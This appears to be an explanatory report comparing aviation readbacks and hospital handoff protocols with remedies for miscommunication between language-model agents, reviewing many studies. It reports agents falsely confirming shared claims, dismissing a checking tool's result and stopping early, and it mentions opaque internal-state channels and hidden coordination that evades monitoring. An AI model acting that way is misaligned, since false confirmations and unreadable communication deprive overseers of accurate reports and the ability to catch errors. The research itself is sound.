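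The NTSB blamed the 1990 crash of Avianca Flight 52 mainly on the crew's failure to manage the fuel and declare an emergency. It also cited the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed with the second point. In a statement quoted in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he argued that "Mayday" and "emergency" were adequate terms and that the crew had failed to use them.

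Hart's objection applies to any fixed vocabulary, which protects only people who know and use it. But the board also suggested giving its proposed term, "emergency low fuel", a numerical definition, such as 20 minutes until the tanks are dry. A tired crew can apply a term tied to a number more easily than one that requires them to judge how serious the situation is. ICAO later introduced the calls "minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel", each with its own defined condition.

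### How often readbacks are wrong

Researchers have listened to recordings of ordinary traffic to find out how often the readback loop works, which accident reports can't show. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered flights between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered control towers, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the approach to airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) did the same kind of analysis with recordings from June 2016.

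| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Errors the controller did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 report | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Towers, 1994 report | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (37%) |
| Approach, 1996 report | 9,409 | About 1% of readbacks | 40% |
| Kansas City, 2016 recordings | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

Wrong readbacks are thus rare, but controllers missed 12 of the 55 that occurred in the three studies that give counts. An uncorrected error occurred roughly once per 600 to 1,200 instructions in those studies, and about once per 250 readbacks in approach control. None of the studies compares these rates with traffic without readbacks, so they don't measure how many accidents readback prevents.

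The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) counted nearly every omitted element as a fault, and so found faults in about 71% of pilots' responses. Only about 4% contained a wrong or transposed item. Chen and colleagues cite another study of approach control in which 6% of readbacks were wrong and controllers missed 92% of the errors. They note that its different method may explain the gap.

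Readback errors are more common with long instructions. In the 1993 study, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Prinzo and colleagues recommend covering no more than three topics in one transmission.

Some pilots who give a wrong readback heard the instruction correctly and misspoke. Chen and colleagues estimate that only about one uncorrected error in 163,000 at US towers puts an aircraft on a runway without authorisation. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about traffic, but it suggests that most uncorrected errors are harmless or caught later.

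These figures have little bearing on agents, because most of the errors involve hearing or remembering numbers. Eight of the nine errors in Kansas City were wrong radio frequencies. Software delivers messages between agents intact, and the receiving agent can reread them. Aviation is also moving some instructions to text, which Lennertz and colleagues expect to remove readback errors. But text allows the two errors that matter most for agents. Lennertz and colleagues note that a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread it.

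### SBAR and I-PASS in hospitals

Hospital trainers have borrowed from aviation. *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, part of a course by the US health-care institute IHI, uses the accident to show how listeners who expect a certain message fill in what they didn't hear. Standard phrases suit a controller's short instructions, but someone taking over ten patients from a doctor needs a summary of a complicated situation, which no standard phrase can supply.

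SBAR, which health-care teams adapted from US Navy practice, structures a message about an immediate problem. A nurse might use it to telephone a doctor:

| Field | What the sender gives | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The problem now | "Her blood pressure has dropped sharply." |
| Background | The relevant history | "She had bowel surgery yesterday." |
| Assessment | What the sender thinks is wrong | "I think she may be bleeding." |
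| Recommendation | What the sender wants done | "Please see her within ten minutes." |

Avianca's first officer was vague about what SBAR puts in its last field, the recommendation. But basic SBAR has no step for the receiver, so the nurse may not learn what the doctor understood.

I-PASS is for passing on responsibility for a patient, usually at the end of a shift. It has five parts:

| Part | Content |
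|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the plan |
| Action list | What remains to be done, when and by whom |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do if it does |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver summarises the case, asks questions and restates the main actions |

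The final part differs from an aviation readback because the doctor taking over has to select what matters and put it together, while pilots repeat the instruction in the same words. This makes a wrong interpretation more likely to show, but harder to check for, because the sender has to judge whether a differently worded account means the same thing.

### What the hospital studies found

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They introduced it to trainee doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals and compared six months before with six months after, covering 10,740 admissions in total. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors, which doctors then classified without knowing which period each case came from.

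| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

The study had no randomised control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed nearly constant, which is some reassurance, since healthier patients or less thorough detection would probably have lowered it too. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Besides introducing the five headings, the hospitals had doctors attend workshops, practise handoffs and receive feedback from senior colleagues who watched them, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the receiver's synthesis.

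Later studies also found benefits, but their evidence is less direct. When Starmer and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals, handoff-related harm fell by 47%, but this figure came from doctors' own reports. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of a similar programme in eight intensive care units. Clinicians less often said that a poor handoff had left them unprepared, but patients did not leave intensive care sooner.

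The evidence for SBAR is weaker. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller et al., 2018) reviewed eleven studies that measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly and six showed no significant change. Another eleven appeared to improve, but the studies did not test them for statistical significance. The reviewers called the evidence moderate and noted the lack of high-quality research. SBAR may be less effective than I-PASS because it lacks a check by the receiver, or hospitals may have introduced it with less training. These studies do not distinguish between the two explanations.

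### Would fixed words and required fields help agents?

Aviation and medicine combine at least four mechanisms: words with fixed meanings, required fields, confirmation by the receiver and a duty to challenge. These mechanisms may not all transfer equally well to language models. The discussion below is based mostly on how the models work rather than on direct trials with agents.

A short list of words with fixed meanings looks promising where a mistake would do serious harm. A team of agents could reserve "disable" for switching an account off and "delete" for erasing it, and ban "remove", which could mean either. Pilots need years of practice with such terms, but a developer can put the definitions in every agent's instructions. The list would have to stay short, since agents take on far more varied work than controllers do. Pilots and controllers also use standard phrases only where they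 need them most, and plain language for the rest.

A model may fall back on a word's everyday meaning instead of its assigned definition, as the Avianca controllers did with "priority". In Yang and colleagues' rewriting experiment, one model misread technical words that the rewriter had copied into ordinary questions. A ban on a word is easier to enforce than a definition, because software can reject any message that contains "remove" but cannot check whether an agent that wrote "disable" used the word as defined.

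Required fields have a clearer advantage because software can refuse a handoff with an empty field, whereas a busy doctor can skip the contingency plan. A required field also prompts the sender to look for information it might otherwise leave out. If the planner in the software-release example had to list exceptions, it would have a reason to search its context and find the payment partner's two accounts, though it could still write "none". The same applies to the four parts of a binding condition described earlier.

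### Repeating the words or stating the plan

A word-for-word readback is probably the least useful of these practices for agents. It would confirm only that the text arrived, which the software already ensures. A language model can copy "remove the old test accounts" perfectly and then delete accounts it should only have disabled. The Tenerife accident shows that people can make the same kind of error after a correct readback.

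Stating the planned action can reveal problems that a readback of the original sentence would miss. Suppose the data agent replies, "I will permanently delete these 214 accounts, which have had no login for 90 days", and lists them. The planner can now see that the data agent took "remove" to mean delete. It may also recognise the payment partner's accounts in the list, although it forgot to mention them.

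The planner still has to compare the plan with what it meant. Trained controllers miss many wrong readbacks, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt that agents would do better. In examples from CooperBench and the maze experiment, an agent did not challenge a partner's statement that conflicted with the agent's own information.

A readback check can also miss errors when both agents run on the same model. If the planner has misread the engineer, the data agent may misread the planner's words in the same way, so its plan would match what the planner mistakenly intended. The plan would then pass, because the check compares it with the planner's intention and not with what the engineer wanted. Using a different model for the check, or showing the plan to the engineer, should catch more of these shared errors.

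*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a small classifier that sorts human readbacks into correct ones, known types of error and unfamiliar cases. It classified 91% of readbacks correctly on partly artificial dialogues. When errors are rare, a checker with this accuracy can still raise far more false alarms than it catches errors. If 10 of every 1,000 readbacks were wrong and the checker were right 91% of the time on both correct and incorrect readbacks, it would catch about 9 errors and raise about 89 false alarms.

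The way a checker scores mismatches also matters, because an average can hide a serious error. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that records an instruction to descend to flight level 240 as 250. A weighted average of the fields gives the model 0.68 out of 1, because everything else is right. A stricter score, in which one serious error outweighs the correct fields, gives it 0.02. Across 200 outputs, the stricter score agreed best with controllers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.44 for the standard measure. By the same logic, an agent that compares a plan with a request should look for serious differences rather than broad similarity, since "delete the old test accounts" and "disable the old test accounts" differ by one word but call for different actions.

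### A duty to challenge and the cost of checking

At Tenerife, the KLM flight engineer heard Pan Am say it would report when it was clear of the runway. He asked the captain whether the other aircraft was still there. The captain answered emphatically that it was clear, and nobody in the cockpit objected again before the impact about 13 seconds later. According to the FAA account, investigators believed the captain's prestige may have silenced the crew. Airlines now train crews to speak up and captains to listen. In the Avianca case, controllers had a duty to clarify confusing messages, but none asked what "priority" meant.

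Language models have no career to protect, so they have one less reason to stay silent. But developers train them to follow instructions and be helpful, and failure to ask for clarification was one of the more common inter-agent failures in MAST. An instruction to challenge unclear requests could help if it also gives the agent a legitimate way to stop. Otherwise the agent may note its doubt and carry on. The flight engineer's experience suggests that a challenge must also lead to a check of the facts. If the planner only repeats that the accounts are safe to remove, the data agent has no new evidence. Software could block the deletion until someone supplies evidence or a person approves it.

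Checking takes up radio time for pilots and controllers, because only one person can speak on a frequency at once. In the Kansas City recordings, the channel was busy 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Agents can exchange messages without waiting for a shared channel, so an extra confirmation usually delays them little, but each reply takes computation and adds to the text that both agents must process. A misreading may also do harm after it is corrected, because the wrong version stays in the context window with the right one and the agent could return to it later.

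Pilots must read back a runway clearance but not every remark. These drawbacks are a reason for agents, similarly, to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting accounts, and not for actions like reading a table. However, the receiver may not know which kind of action the sender has in mind. Requiring confirmation whenever an agent is about to use a particular tool, such as the database's delete command, avoids that problem because it works even if neither agent notices the ambiguity.

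## Tests of remedies in language-model agents

Remedies for misunderstanding between agents need testing even when they sound sensible, as does a rule that agents must confirm before they delete anything. Group chats and peer review also sound sensible, but they did not reliably help when researchers tested them on teams of agents. The most useful tests run the same team on the same tasks with and without a single change, and report what extra resources the change used. Most published tests change several things at once.

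### Structured messages and documents

MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate software companies, but MetaGPT's agents pass each other structured documents, while ChatDev's agents chat. Comparing the two systems can't show which form of message works better, because they also differ in their roles, prompts and workflow.

In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a leader and three workers built Python projects from written requirements. In one version, the workers sent each other free-form messages. In the other, they could communicate only through two kinds of structured record. Both versions used the same models, plan, division of work and shared workspace.

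One kind of record holds a finding, for example that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, and identifies the part of the code it concerns. When another worker opens that code, the software shows the finding to that worker. The other kind is a contract, which lists the names, inputs and outputs that a worker's module will offer to the rest of the project. The software turns the contract into placeholder code that teammates can build on at once, and it rejects the finished module if the module doesn't match the contract. If the contract changes, workers who depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

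Across five models and three benchmarks, the team with structured records had an average test pass rate of 52%, compared with about 41% for the team with free messages and 47% for a single agent. The structured team took 16.5% less time than the free-message team but used 46% more output tokens than a single agent. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the largest benchmark, the single agent scored 65%, the free-message team 51% and the structured team 68%. Most of the 17 percentage points that the records added for that model therefore made up for the 14 points lost by splitting the work.

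The format alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the software also acted on the records. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, it found at least one contract violation in 54% of tasks. These checks target the broken promises that were common in CooperBench. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the checks, so the same format without checks might have done no better than prose.

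Sometimes the simplest remedy is to avoid the handoff. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the team size, it gave 39 of 104 projects to a single worker. The average score stayed the same and the average time fell by 19%.

### What a schema can check

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical schema for messages between agents. Each message must have a sender, a receiver, content in ordinary text, and one of eight performatives, such as "inform", "request" or "query". Software can therefore reject a message that has no receiver or an unknown performative. It would accept "Remove the old test accounts" as a valid request, as well as a request whose content is an empty string.

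A more detailed schema leaves less room for misunderstanding but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the planner must enter an action ("disable" or "delete"), a number of days without a login and a list of exceptions. Software can check that the action is one of the two, the number is whole and the list exists. But the planner may count only logins by people, while the data agent also counts automatic logins by other programs. They would then select different accounts even if both used 90 days.

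*MASBench* (2026) describes message checks for agents that carry resources in a simulated world. Its software writes part of each message directly from the agent's position and goal, and rejects unsupported coordinates and invented quantities. These checks can catch false statements as well as malformed ones, but only where the software has its own record of the facts.

### When strict formats hurt

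A strict format could also make agents worse at their task, for instance if filling in the fields distracts a model from the problem. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) compared typed messages with free text in teams of up to 25 agents. Each agent held an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. It had to get its message to the agent with the right key, often through several others, and get the decrypted text back. In the typed version, agents could send only three types of message, each with fixed fields.

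Free text raised the average success rate for seven of the eleven open-weight models and lowered it for the other four. The table shows the share of agents that succeeded in a ring of 25.

| Model | Typed messages | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 75% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 57% | 47% |

The effect on the number of messages also depended on the model. When the agents formed a chain, GLM-5.2 sent about 1,250 messages in the strict, typed version, nearly half of them duplicates, and about 570 in free text. Qwen3.6 27B sent more messages in free text, over 1,150 compared with about 550 in the typed version. Each condition had only three runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

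The results of *CypherMAS* show that even a message format built for the task can hinder coordination. They don't show that writing in a fixed format weakens reasoning itself, because the agents could reason freely before they sent a message. The task also contains no ambiguous requests, where fixed fields might help most. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, all five models did better on average with structured records than with free messages. If the format harmed their reasoning, the benefits of the system outweighed the harm. Developers can limit this risk by letting a model reason in prose before it fills in the form.

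### Clarifying questions at handoffs

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a small model that reads each message between agents and either lets it pass or sends one of them a brief question. They tested it in four existing multi-agent systems on maths, general knowledge and programming questions, leaving the rest of each system unchanged. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, or by 4.4 to 4.7 points when GPT-5 wrote the questions instead.

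The small model was much cheaper, as one of the systems showed on school maths problems:

| Who asks the questions | Accuracy | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.3% | – | – |
| Small trained model | 94.9% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 29% | 34% |

One question was enough in 82.5% of cases where a detail was missing, but in only 58.3% of cases where agents used the same name or variable for different things. The second problem is closer to misunderstanding in the strict sense.

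Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the work, because many errors were wrong intermediate results, not misunderstandings. GPT-5 was also far stronger than the agents it questioned, which ran on GPT-4o mini, so its questions may have hinted at the answers. Such hints can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini also raised accuracy when it asked the questions. The study doesn't show how much this questioning would help the much stronger agents of late 2026.

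Asking too often can slow agents down and make them less accurate. The small model's training penalised it for asking repeatedly. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty, the extra time on a programming test rose from 3% to 18%, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3%. Yang and colleagues warn that in large networks, agents that ask by default could cause "query flooding", a problem that limited search in peer-to-peer networks. If every message led to one question and one answer, the number of messages would triple.

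### Acknowledgement and readback

No published trial appears to directly test readback between language-model agents. Such a trial should compare repeating a message word for word with stating the planned action, and keep everything else the same. It should also include a team that doesn't use readback but gets the same extra computation, since agents might improve just by spending longer on the task.

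The closest evidence comes from *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), which tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on four kinds of puzzle. In one, an agent that can see a map guides a partner that can move but can't see the map. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. The researchers then added six instructions to the prompts, one of which told agents to describe things precisely, ask when something was unclear and confirm shared understanding before proceeding. With these instructions, pairs solved 70.5% of 200 puzzles, and successful conversations became slightly shorter, from an average of 11.1 turns to 10.6.

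The other five instructions covered behaviors such as questioning assumptions and changing a failed strategy, so the effect of confirmation alone is unknown. Attention to feedback may have mattered more. In the original runs, agents failed to act on feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones.

Agents can also confirm false claims. In one PARLEY conversation, a checking tool reported that the agents' pattern still differed from the target in one place, but both agents declared that the patterns matched and blamed the tool. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) describes runs in which one agent reported a phase as complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped too early. In matching runs without messages, the agents kept working and finished.

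*Silo-Bench* (2026) describes a more favourable example, in which ten agents each confirmed their understanding with two neighbours before submitting an answer, and all ten succeeded. Failed runs had no such checks. The checks may not have caused the success, however, because the researchers did not assign some teams to check and others not to. A confirmation is probably more useful when the agent giving it has compared the claim with its own evidence.

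### Shared specifications

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how much a shared specification helps agents that can't message each other. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half the functions of a small program component. To make conflicts likely, the researcher told one agent to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, which look up each entry by a key. The combined code passed 58% of tests when the agents had a full specification and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent, which could also see how the component stored its data, passed 89% and 56% in the same two conditions.

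In a second experiment, another agent merged two halves of a program that had been written from the short version of the specification. When this agent received the full specification, the merged program passed 89% of tests, about the same as a single agent's work. Adding a report that listed the conflicts between the halves made no difference without the full specification and slightly lowered the score with it. This is likely because the report showed where the halves disagreed but not what the program should do.

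The merging agent could see and rewrite everything, so some of its success may come from one agent finishing the job. CooperBench's results with a lead agent raise the same possibility. The whole merging experiment cost $3.54.

### A named person in charge

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve changes to a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

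No program could meet both requirements. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 14 patients and discharging 86 would cost $99,000, just under the limit, so a program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the sepsis cases. The experiment tested how agents would resolve this conflict.

Single agents caught more of the cases than teams did, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. The table shows how much some of the changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

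| Change | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety.

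The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in ordinary teams less often tested the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it missed sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. These behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

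In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points. Using the document and lead together was again the most reliable remedy, but with Opus 4.6 the team remained 8 points below a single agent.

Most of these failures could have happened without any agent misreading a message. A coder that notices a fault in someone else's module and leaves it alone may have understood its instructions. A lead therefore helps most when information is available but no agent acts on it. ChatDev improved slightly when only the senior agent could end a conversation, which is consistent with this. The higher safety scores also had a drawback, since catching more cases meant treating more patients. All the agents ran on Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

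### Training agents to communicate

The small model in *AgentAsk* learned to ask questions in two stages. It first imitated a stronger model's decisions about when to ask, whom to ask and what to say. It then practised, earning rewards for questions that settled a problem and for correct final answers. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer in the second stage, accuracy on the programming test was 79.7%, barely above the 79.0% without questions. With the full set of rewards, it was 83.6%. A team exchanges many messages before it reaches an answer, so the answer alone gives little information about which question helped.

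Only the model asking the questions received this training. Training the agents themselves to write and read messages better is a different problem, and the ToMAS experiment could not show whether its method worked.

Developers can instead tune the agents' written instructions. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) had software rewrite each agent's instructions in turn, based on how the team performed. Average results improved on seven of nine tasks. The best configuration gained 24 percentage points, but the worst lost 16, so developers would need to test the new instructions before using them. Tuning became harder as teams grew. It showed more promise when messages had a fixed structure, although this does not show that fixed-structure messages worked best overall.

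### Channels that pass internal states

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers and uses them to calculate the next word. In a non-verbal channel, the sender passes some of these numbers to the receiver, which continues its own calculation from them. Two copies of one model can use the same numbers, but different models generally need a trained converter because they represent text differently.

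Such a channel could save the time spent writing and reading, and preserve details the words leave out, such as how close a decision was. The confidence-laundering experiment described earlier only weakly supports this, because no second agent used the internal state.

People can't read these messages directly, which makes failures harder to investigate. The MAST, CooperBench and PARLEY studies all relied on readable messages to find out what had gone wrong. If the data agent deleted the wrong accounts after receiving a list of numbers, an engineer would see the deletion but might not be able to tell whether the planner had left out the exceptions or the data agent had misread them. A missing exception would also be harder to detect with software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists communication that people can no longer follow among its safety concerns, along with hidden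 coordination that evades monitoring.

Sending ordinary text along with the internal state would help only partly, because the receiver could still act on something in the internal state that is missing from the text.

### Which remedy suits which failure

The table covers the five points at which a message can fail, and adds a row for requirements that a handoff weakens.

| Point of failure | Remedy with the best evidence | Main gap |
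|---|---|---|
| The sender omits something | Pass on the full record (Liu), or have every agent share its facts first (HiddenBench) | Long jobs whose records exceed the context window |
| The sender words the message loosely | State the required output (Yang and colleagues), or share a full specification (Chacón Sartori) | Long instructions with many exceptions |
| The receiver misreads the message | Ask selective questions at handoffs (Lin and colleagues) | Direct trials of readback, and tests with stronger agents |
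| The receiver understands but does not act on it | Have software deliver findings and check agreements (Xue and colleagues), or name a lead (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Separating the effect of the format from that of the checks |
| The receiver carries out the task badly | Check the result with software (Xue and colleagues) | Errors that the checks do not cover |
| A handoff weakens a requirement | Restore the instruction to stop (Sun and colleagues) | Detecting the change without the original record |
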